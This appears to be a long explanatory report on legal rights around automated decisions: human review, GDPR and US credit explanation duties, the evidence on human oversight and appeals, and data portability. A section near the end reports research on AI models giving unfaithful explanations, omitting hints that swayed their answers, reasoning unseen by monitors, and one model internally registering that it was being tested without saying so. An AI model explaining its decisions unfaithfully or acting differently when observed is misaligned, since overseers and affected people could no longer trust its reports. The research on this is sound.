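| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant and solely automated | A ban with exceptions, and human intervention if the contract or consent exception applies | In force; changes under negotiation |
| UK 2025 act | Significant, with no meaningful human involvement | Human intervention on request | In force |
| EU platform work directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account, and similar harm | A human decision, and review on request | National laws due by 2 December |
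| Colorado's 2026 act | Consequential, such as on jobs and loans | Human review where commercially reasonable | Enacted; due in force January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Significant, where technology replaces or substantially replaces a human | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human | Businesses must comply by January 2027 |

### Should there be a stand-alone right?

All these laws address human involvement as part of another area of law, such as data protection, employment or consumer law. Yuval Shany, an Israeli law professor who once chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, argued in 2023 that international human rights law should recognise a separate right to a human decision.

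Shany's case rests partly on gaps in existing rights. The right to a fair trial covers courts, the ban on discrimination covers biased results, and privacy covers the data. None of them clearly covers someone whom an accurate and unbiased system has refused a visa, and who objects that no person ever considered their situation. For Shany, that objection is about dignity, because a human official can feel the weight of the decision, make an exception out of compassion and answer for the result. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson add the democratic argument that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, and software, unlike a judge, can't become a defendant.

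Unlike Article 22, a stand-alone right could also apply in countries without strong data protection law and to decisions where a human is present but does nothing.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reached the opposite conclusion in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2020. He examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found none that supports it in general. The right could leave people worse off, because a good predictive tool may make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces. An automated process can give people a say and reasons for the outcome, which many human decisions do not. Humans, like machines, treat people as members of a group, since a loan officer also generalises from past customers. He also thinks that harm to society as a whole does not call for a human in each individual case.

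Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A tool is calibrated, in the basic sense, if its predictions match what happens. For example, of the people it gives a 20% risk of missing payments, about 20% should miss them. Courts could require the state to test its tools for accuracy and discrimination, and people harmed by a bad tool could challenge it.

Calibration does not settle every complaint, because it describes a group. The Lyon tool's 20% estimate might be right for people with the applicant's income history without accounting for her maternity leave. She needs a way to add that fact and have it count. Huq can reply that this is an argument for letting her correct the record, after which software could reconsider her file. When he wrote in 2020, that would have worked only if the forms had the right boxes. Software can now read her letter, so the need for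 someone to understand it is a weaker reason to insist on a human than it was then.

The remaining part of Shany's argument, about dignity and responsibility, does not depend on how good the software is. It is strongest for decisions such as a prison sentence or the removal of a child, where the state uses force against someone and many people would want a person to answer for it even if a machine made fewer errors. It is much weaker for a car loan, where most applicants would probably prefer the quicker and more accurate answer. France's 1978 law made roughly this distinction by setting a stricter rule for courts, but later European law applied one test to both banks and ministries.

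The two proposals also differ in who could enforce them. A rejected applicant can tell a court that nobody looked at her case, although proving it may take years, as the Uber drivers found. She can't check whether a tool is calibrated without the results for thousands of other people. Huq's right would therefore depend on regulators or courts that can order companies and governments to hand over those records. It might protect more people than a human reviewer would, but few of them could use it without help.

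## Can people get an explanation of an automated decision?

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. In the EU, the GDPR has required companies to provide information about fully automated decisions since 2018. Lawyers argued for years over whether this gave people a right to an explanation, until the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that it did. Regulators have begun to impose fines, but in the few tests where customers asked for an explanation, most got a vague answer.

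### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the early 1970s, American lenders often turned down married women who applied for credit in their own names. Congress banned this in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Two years later it extended the ban to discrimination based on race, religion, age and other grounds, and required lenders to tell rejected applicants why. This requirement makes discrimination harder to hide and helps applicants correct mistakes.

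A lender normally has 30 days to respond to an application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough, but "length of residence" is. The lender does not have to explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. According to the official commentary on the rules, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

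The commentary suggests how a lender with a points system can choose which reasons to give. Suppose the pass mark is 110, and applicants who just pass have on average 20 points for time at their address, 40 for income and 50 for past payments. A rejected applicant has 8, 35 and 52, for a total of 95. She is furthest below the average on time at her address, by 12 points, and next on income, by 5, so the lender would list those reasons in that order in her letter.

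When a lender scores applicants by adding up points, it can see which variables lowered a score. In a machine learning model, the effect of one variable can depend on many others, so lenders often use a separate method to estimate which ones mattered most, and the estimate can be wrong. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer lending, examined how car loan companies selected the reasons they gave. According to its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), some of the companies' models used more than a thousand variables, and the companies had not checked that their way of selecting reasons was accurate, so examiners told them to test it. The agency's position was that a lender is not excused because its model is too complicated to understand.

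Federal supervision has shrunk since then, but lenders' duty to explain refusals has not changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) also lists a 2023 circular on the sample forms lenders use for refusals. The circulars only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. In 2026 the agency rewrote parts of the rules under the Act, mainly to end liability for practices that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to the requirement to give reasons for refusal.

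The CFPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) describes a plan to cut examinations by at least half and concentrate on institutions that take deposits, a group that excludes many car finance companies and online lenders. The agency is still checking refusal notices as part of its work on "debanking", where banks turn customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business.

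States can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the student loan company Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts. The attorney general's *In the matter of Earnest Operations LLC* alleges that employees who turned down an application had to pick one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, and that the menu at times left out factors the company's model used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's university. If the real reason was missing, the employee allegedly picked another. Earnest denied the allegations, and the settlement also covered alleged discrimination, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money was for the explanations.

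Applicants can also sue under the Act, but they are unlikely to notice that a lender gave the wrong reason, because it looks much like a correct one. Someone has to inspect the lender's systems to find the error, so the cut in examinations makes it less likely to be found.

### The argument over the GDPR

The articles of the GDPR do not contain the phrase "right to explanation". Whether it creates one depends on how four provisions fit together.

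| Provision | What it provides | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company must tell people about solely automated decisions when it obtains their data or soon after, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Yes |
| Article 15(1)(h) | People can request the same information | Yes |
| Article 22(3) | People can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision | Yes |
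| Recital 71 | The safeguards should also include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No, but courts use recitals to interpret articles |

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, started the argument in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied. They wrote that the regulation would in effect create a right to explanation, relying mainly on the phrase "meaningful information" in Articles 13 to 15. They expected companies that used neural networks to find this right difficult to comply with, because the workings of those networks are hard to put into words.

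Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in 2017 that no such right existed. They separated an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of why it reached a particular decision. Only recital 71 mentions the second kind, and a recital cannot create a right that the articles leave out. The omission looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had wanted to include an explanation among the safeguards in the article itself. Articles 13 and 14 could not supply the right either, because they apply when a company obtains the data, usually before it has decided anything. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to the "envisaged" consequences of the processing, so Wachter and her colleagues thought it also covered only the system in general. They called what was left a right to be informed.

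Later that year the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that Articles 13 to 15 were enough without the recital. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can understand it and use it to exercise their other rights, such as contesting the decision. They also doubted that explaining a system could be separated from explaining its decisions. If a model always gives the same output for the same data, anyone who fully understands the model can work out what it did in a particular case.

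The difference would matter to the woman in Lyon whose bank automatically refused her a car loan. On Wachter's reading, she could learn that the bank scores applicants on income, employment and past payments. On Selbst and Powles's reading, she could learn that she was refused because her income fell last year. She would then know to tell the bank about her maternity leave.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

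A case about a €10-a-month phone contract settled most of this argument. An Austrian mobile phone company refused the contract to a woman, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything it had not already disclosed was a trade secret.

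Dun & Bradstreet Austria lost in court in October 2019. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it had shown her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

The Austrian judgment was final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that CK already had enough information, so she took the council to court. The judges there had to work out exactly what the company owed her, and they appointed an expert, who listed four things:

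- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth and address;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as an age band.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check all this, so the company would have to supply a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

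In February 2022 the Vienna court sent six questions to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked how detailed information has to be to count as "meaningful", and whether it must be enough for the person to contest the decision and check that the explanation is true. It also asked what should happen if giving that information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access in such cases as a general rule.

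On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the decision-making mechanism and its result. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people cannot properly contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The Court used recital 71 to support this reading of the article, which avoids Wachter's objection that a recital cannot create a right by itself.

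The explanation must cover "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how. If Dun & Bradstreet had used a different assessment from the one it showed CK, it had to explain how it reached that assessment and why the two differed.

A company cannot meet this duty just by handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A page of coefficients would have described CK's score accurately without showing her why she failed. The judges also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining its decision. They suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, for example that three years at the same address instead of one would have been enough to pass.

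An explanation like this is easy to understand, but it covers only the changes the company chooses to mention. CK also could not verify it without much of the information the expert had asked for. The judges neither required nor forbade companies to disclose a formula alongside a plain explanation. They pointed out that she could use the general right of access to check whether the data about her were correct, which would reveal a wrong address but not a mistake in the model.

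Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information when it would compromise a business secret. The EU Court of Justice held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

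This means the company that benefits from secrecy no longer decides what stays secret. Regulators also need staff who can understand a scoring model. CK would have to trust their judgment, since she might never see the material herself.

The ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It did not end CK's case, which went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after she had won a final judgment.

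### Fines for refusing to explain

In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically rejected several people's credit card applications although they had good credit. When they asked for reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. The authority's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) reports that it reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and improved its procedure, and that the company accepted the penalty. The fine made up nearly two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in GDPR fines that the authority had imposed that year.

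The Hamburg customers had asked for an explanation themselves, so the case is better evidence of ordinary use of the right than most test cases. But the fine went to the state, and nothing in the statement suggests that anyone got a credit card.

Austria's regulator also acted that month, after a complaint from the privacy group noyb. An energy supplier had rejected a customer because of an automated score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the regulator restricted the scoring for breaking Article 22 and ordered both companies to disclose information about it.

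Regulators could enforce the duty to explain before the Court of Justice confirmed it. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated credit card refusal (Digital Policy Alert, *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*). The customer had a high income and a good credit score, but the bank would only describe its scoring in general terms. The Uber drivers also won access to their information in Amsterdam that year. The 2025 ruling mainly makes it harder for a company to argue that a general description is enough.

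### What happens when customers ask

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when ordinary customers ask for an explanation. Between December 2018 and May 2021, they had 26 volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden ask their own home insurers how they set the premium, citing Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Each company got only one request, so that identical letters would not reveal the study.

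Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factors. By the researchers' coding, 17 named some factors, most often the customer's address, but did not explain how they affected the price. Only four explained the effect of at least one factor. One of these, a Danish insurer, told its customer that people in areas with few burglaries pay less. None of the replies seemed to give a complete explanation. The replies took between two hours and two and a half months, and some were only about 50 words long.

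Several insurers denied that the GDPR applied to their prices. One in Finland argued that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an insurance officer makes the final decision, and one in Poland said its software played only a supporting role. The researchers could not tell whether these claims were true or evasive. Many insurers also cited business secrecy, although some were fairly open about everything except the formula.

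The study is weak evidence that insurers broke the law, but better evidence of what information companies offer when they think they have a choice. Dexe and colleagues identified only three clear breaches, all because of delay. A home insurance premium may not affect anyone significantly enough to fall under Article 22, and it is unclear whether the right to information extends to other automated decisions. The law requires information "at least in those cases", and they found that the Swedish and Finnish versions suggest a broader duty than the English one.

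Twelve German policyholders who sent similar requests to 11 household insurers in spring 2021 had mixed results too. Nine insurers answered within the one-month deadline and one took over four months. The other never answered, and when the customer phoned, she learned that nobody read the mailbox she had written to. Two customers of the same insurer got different explanations. The best reply listed the factors and their weights, so the customer could see what might lower her premium.

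None of the 12 people had used their right of access before, and several had trouble finding out where to send the request, even with a template letter. The sample is tiny, but their experience fits the impression that regulators have enforced the right to an explanation in a few cases while most people don't use it. Both tests predate the 2025 ruling, which may have improved the answers people get.

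American lenders must give or offer applicants reasons without being asked, so their duty is probably more useful to most people than the GDPR's, although the reasons are shorter and cover only credit.

### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision about someone on a high-risk AI system's output, that person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

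The right covers decisions in which a human took part, so a bank could not avoid it by having a loan officer confirm each refusal, as it might under the GDPR. But it covers only uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Life and health insurance are on the list, but home insurance is not, so the 26 insurers would not have to explain their decisions under Article 86. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

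The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it from another company and know little about how it works. That may be why the article requires an explanation of the system's role and not its logic. People can complain to a national regulator, but the Act sets no maximum fine for companies that breach Article 86, so any penalty depends on national law.

The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies complained that the technical standards were not ready, and the EU postponed the rules in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.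 Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the provisions the regulation did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. The postponement concerns the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a later chapter, among the remedies, so read literally it is in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter. A bank could therefore argue that it legally has no such system until December 2027.

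A rejected applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before then unless a court settles the point. She may not know that she could ask for an explanation, because the duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*. Systems already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

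Two narrower EU directives, whose deadlines have already passed, should help some people sooner. The platform work directive gives couriers and drivers a right to an explanation of decisions that software makes or supports. The consumer credit directive lets borrowers ask for a clear explanation of a credit check that involves automated processing, including its logic and risks.

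## Do human review and explanations help the people affected?

In experiments, people who check a machine's advice catch some of its mistakes but also reject some correct advice. Explanations do not reliably help them tell good advice from bad. Appeals look more promising, since American health insurers reverse a large share of the refusals that patients challenge. However, patients challenge only slightly more than one in ten refusals.

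### People who check a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 laws, bills and other policy documents with the research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence was against the policies. Only seven of the documents called for "meaningful" oversight, and none of those defined it precisely. They mostly described it as review by people who could overrule the software, understood it and considered all the relevant information. Green found that people who can overrule an algorithm tend to do it in the wrong cases, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit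 instructions to check. When London police tried live facial recognition, officers judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and several studies have found that they are harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on judges and AI, reports more mixed results. Judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. The review also covers a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

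Two experiments published in 2026 measured both kinds of mistake. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Time pressure did not make them switch wrongly more often, but it made their estimates worse. Too little data remained after filtering to run the planned statistical tests, so the net loss of nine correct answers may be due to chance.

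The other experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have made them more sceptical of bad advice, but it did not seem to make them more willing to take good advice.

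The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. A loan officer with 72 seconds for each refusal is in a similar position, because she can confirm a refusal with one click but has to read the file to reverse it.

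Some of the more discouraging results may come from testing the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online crowd workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for review by doctors or judges, but less so for review by a loan officer who has to clear 400 files a day and has much the same incentive to hurry as a crowd worker.

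Human review can also add errors when the software is fairly accurate. Suppose the software makes 100 decisions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors but wrongly reverses 6 of the 90 correct decisions leaves 11 errors instead of 10. The more accurate the software is, the more careful a reviewer has to be to improve on it.

Whether human review helps the people affected depends partly on which way the reviewer errs. When the judges overrode the tool, they often jailed defendants it would have released. But when someone asks for a review after a refusal, the reviewer can only uphold the refusal or make a decision that is better for that person. A loan reviewer who is too generous costs the bank money but does the applicant little harm, unless the applicant can't afford the loan.

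### Explanations and the reviewer

Legislators often hope that explanations will help reviewers spot mistakes. Green cites studies in which explanations did not improve people's use of algorithmic predictions and sometimes made them trust incorrect predictions more. In one study, people's trust rose even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Another found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its errors.

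Explanations do reduce over-reliance on a machine's answer when checking it is easy compared with doing the task unaided, according to research on human users summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software. If a bank's software refuses someone because of missed payments in March, an officer can check the March statement, but she has no similarly simple way to check a 70% likelihood of default based on 300 variables.

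People also rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. A law could easily require this, but the reviewer would then have to do the whole job by hand, and the company would lose most of the time it hoped to save by buying the software.

These experiments test decision-makers, so they do not show whether people who receive an explanation are more likely to appeal or to win.

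### Few people appeal, and many who do win

There are unusually detailed figures on appeals in US health insurance. Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. They increasingly use AI to review these requests, but the figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they show how well review works in general rather than how well it corrects decisions made by software.

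Many older and disabled Americans choose private Medicare Advantage plans in place of the government-run Medicare programme. Insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorisation requests under these plans in 2024, in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals they appealed.

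Insurers reversed four in five of the refusals that patients appealed, but patients appealed few of them. Out of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 115 and insurers reversed 93. The other 885 stood because nobody challenged them. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the 885 was probably lower than four in five. If it was only 30%, about 265 people were still wrongly refused, nearly three times as many as the appeals helped.

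By the same figures, getting more patients to appeal would help more people than making appeals more successful. If insurers reversed every refusal that patients appealed, 22 more people per 1,000 would benefit. If twice as many people appealed, 46 more would benefit, even if only 40% of the extra appeals succeeded.

The government-run programme requires prior authorisation for only a few services, but its 2022 figures show the same effect.

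| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversed per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 93 |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 52 |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% | 15 |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 10 |

Appeals over medical equipment were more than twice as likely to succeed as appeals over ambulances, but they helped about a fifth as many of the people who had been refused.

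Green argues that so few people appeal partly because a right to human review puts the burden on those the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Even for those who do use it, a remedy can be slow. KFF also describes the insurers' process as complicated and time-consuming, and a patient who wins may have gone without treatment in the meantime.

The insurance figures are evidence against Green's view that review on request is unlikely to produce better decisions in most settings. A patient who appeals can add a scan or a doctor's letter that was missing from the first request, whereas in most of the experiments people saw the machine's advice but nobody contested it. KFF points out that a high reversal rate could mean either that the first decision was wrong or that the paperwork was incomplete. If the paperwork was incomplete, a refusal that explained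 which document was missing might help as much as an appeal.

Automatic review may help patients more than a right to request it. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its refusal on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces have no such automatic medical review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. A government inspector has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers consider first appeals more carefully because an outside reviewer may see the case next. The three groups of patients differ in other ways, so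 this is only one possible explanation.

Insurers published the 2025 figures under a new federal rule that requires percentages but not counts. An insurer can report that it reversed 0% of appeals without saying whether it received any. Without counts, readers can't use these disclosures to do the calculation above for Medicaid and the marketplaces.

### A true reason that does not help

An explanation is most useful to the person refused if it shows what to change, which even an accurate explanation may not do. The rejected American applicant had 95 of the 110 points she needed. If her letter mentioned only the 12 points she lost for her short time at her address, she could wait until she had lived there as long as the average successful applicant, reapply with 107 points and be refused again. She also needed to know that her income had lowered her score.

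Companies and agencies increasingly have language models write these explanations, and the models often make this mistake. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. They have too much in savings and own a home they could live in, and either fact disqualifies them. Given the rules and the application, a small Google model correctly cited the savings limit but left out the house. If the family spent the savings and reapplied, the agency would refuse them again.

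Arunkumar V tested 20 models on simplified versions of seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid, and scored 141,750 explanations. An explanation counted as useful if changing some of the facts it cited would reverse the decision. When several rules blocked a request, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason still failed this test. The usual checks missed the problem because they measure whether the stated reason is true. A strong model could spot it when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

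The best commercial models passed in 92% to 99% of these cases, and the weaker ones did better when asked for every rule that blocked the request. The problem may therefore shrink as agencies adopt better models. But an explanation can pass this test without saying which change to make. There is also no useful advice to give some applicants, because they are barred by something they can't reasonably change. An honest explanation would make this clear and save them the trouble of reapplying.

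### When the model explains its own decision

In the housing example, the rules made the decision and the model only described it, so anyone could check the description against the rules. A letter that a language model writes on behalf of a separate scoring model can be checked in the same way. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a loan refusal that put the applicant's likelihood of credit risk at 70%, against a limit of 25%, mainly because of the length of the loan. It suggested asking for a loan closer to 18 months. The researchers checked the letter against the scoring model and found its figures and ranking of factors correct. Without such a check, a reader can't tell whether the letter's reasons are real or invented. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that an invented reason for refusing credit can be more persuasive than the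 correct one.

An explanation is much harder to check if a language model makes the decision itself. Suppose the bank in Lyon gives the woman's application to a model, which outputs a refusal and gives unstable income as the reason. Nobody has a list of factors and weights to check this reason against. The model generated both the decision and the reason, and the reason may be plausible but have little to do with what produced the decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what drove the result.

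One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to slip a hint into a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. The measured rate also depends on the method used to classify the models' reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall rate of 69.7% with one method and 82.6% with another.

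*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to what a rejected applicant needs. Eighteen models read short descriptions of people and gave a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether someone had heart disease or earned more than $50,000, with an explanation. Other models then predicted each model's judgment about a slightly different person, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanation eliminated 11% to 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger.

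In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered the car into the four men. In the income test, though, misleading explanations had more to do with education and occupation than with sex or race, so Mayne and colleagues think the models are mostly struggling to describe complicated judgments, not hiding prejudice.

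*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, is more skeptical and considers it unlikely that such explanations come from real introspection. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can help someone predict what a system will do without describing how it works. That may be enough for the woman in Lyon, if the explanation correctly tells her that a steadier income would change the result. But the Court of Justice sets a stricter test, requiring an account of how the company actually reached its decision.

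A requirement to explain AI decisions may be getting harder to meet. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has shifted from trying to fully understand their mechanisms towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is concern that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

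The team is also developing ways to read the internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to turn the numbers inside a language model into a description in words, and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured some of the information in them. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so a bank could hardly use them to justify a refusal in court.

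The bank or a regulator can do a simpler check by running the same application many times as submitted and many times with one fact changed. If the model refuses the woman in 90 of 100 runs with her current income and in 10 of 100 with the previous year's, her income affected the decision, even if the model's explanation didn't mention it. The test takes minutes, but it doesn't show why her income mattered. It can also miss the causes of a refusal when either of two would have been enough alone, as in the housing family's case, unless someone changes both facts at once.

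### Dignity and accountability

Supporters of both rights can reply that accuracy is not the only aim. Green, who is sceptical of human oversight, accepts that government decisions should respond to people's individual circumstances, and cites evidence that people find it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. On this view, a man who loses his disability benefit is entitled to have an official consider his case and to be told the reasons for the decision, even if the official would reach the same result as the software. He, journalists and courts also need those reasons to check whether the agency followed its own rules. Shany argues for a right to a human decision on similar grounds.

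This is a good reply to the experiments, which did not measure respect, but it doesn't justify every form of review. An official who spends 72 seconds on a file is not considering anyone's circumstances, and a made-up explanation is arguably worse for dignity than none. If dignity is the reason for the right, the law should require measures that the accuracy studies never tested, such as talking with the person affected or telling them which official is responsible.

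Green thinks human oversight can harm accountability, because requiring a person to approve each result reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and shifts blame from the managers who bought the system to a junior employee with little power over it. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get approval after public review. That would protect people who never appeal, who made up 885 of every 1,000 in the insurance example. But the proposal applies only to government, and it would not give the man who lost his benefit anyone to talk to.

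## Has data portability made it easier to leave a service?

Data portability has made it only slightly easier to leave most online services. Since 2018, people in the EU have been able to ask a company for a copy of their data and take it to a competitor. Most companies send something, but about 70% of the services in an audit that ran from 2020 to 2022 gave new customers no way to import data. Phone numbers and bank data move much more easily because regulators settled in advance how companies must hand them over.

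### What Article 20 requires

A switching cost is anything a customer must pay or give up to move to a competitor. Someone who has spent eight years building playlists on a music service loses them if she leaves, so she may stay even if a competitor is cheaper or more careful with her data. EU legislators wanted Article 20 of the GDPR to lower these costs and give people more control over their data. They seem to have taken the idea from rules that let customers keep their phone number when they change operator, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025).

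Under the article, the customer can get her data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another service without hindrance. A spreadsheet file would meet this standard, unlike a scanned printout. She can also have the old service send the data directly to the new one "where technically feasible".

The right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR covers only data that a company processes by automated means, on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them. It does not apply to data used on the GDPR's other legal grounds, so it does not require a bank to hand over records kept only to comply with money-laundering law, or a tax office to hand over data it uses to carry out its official duties.

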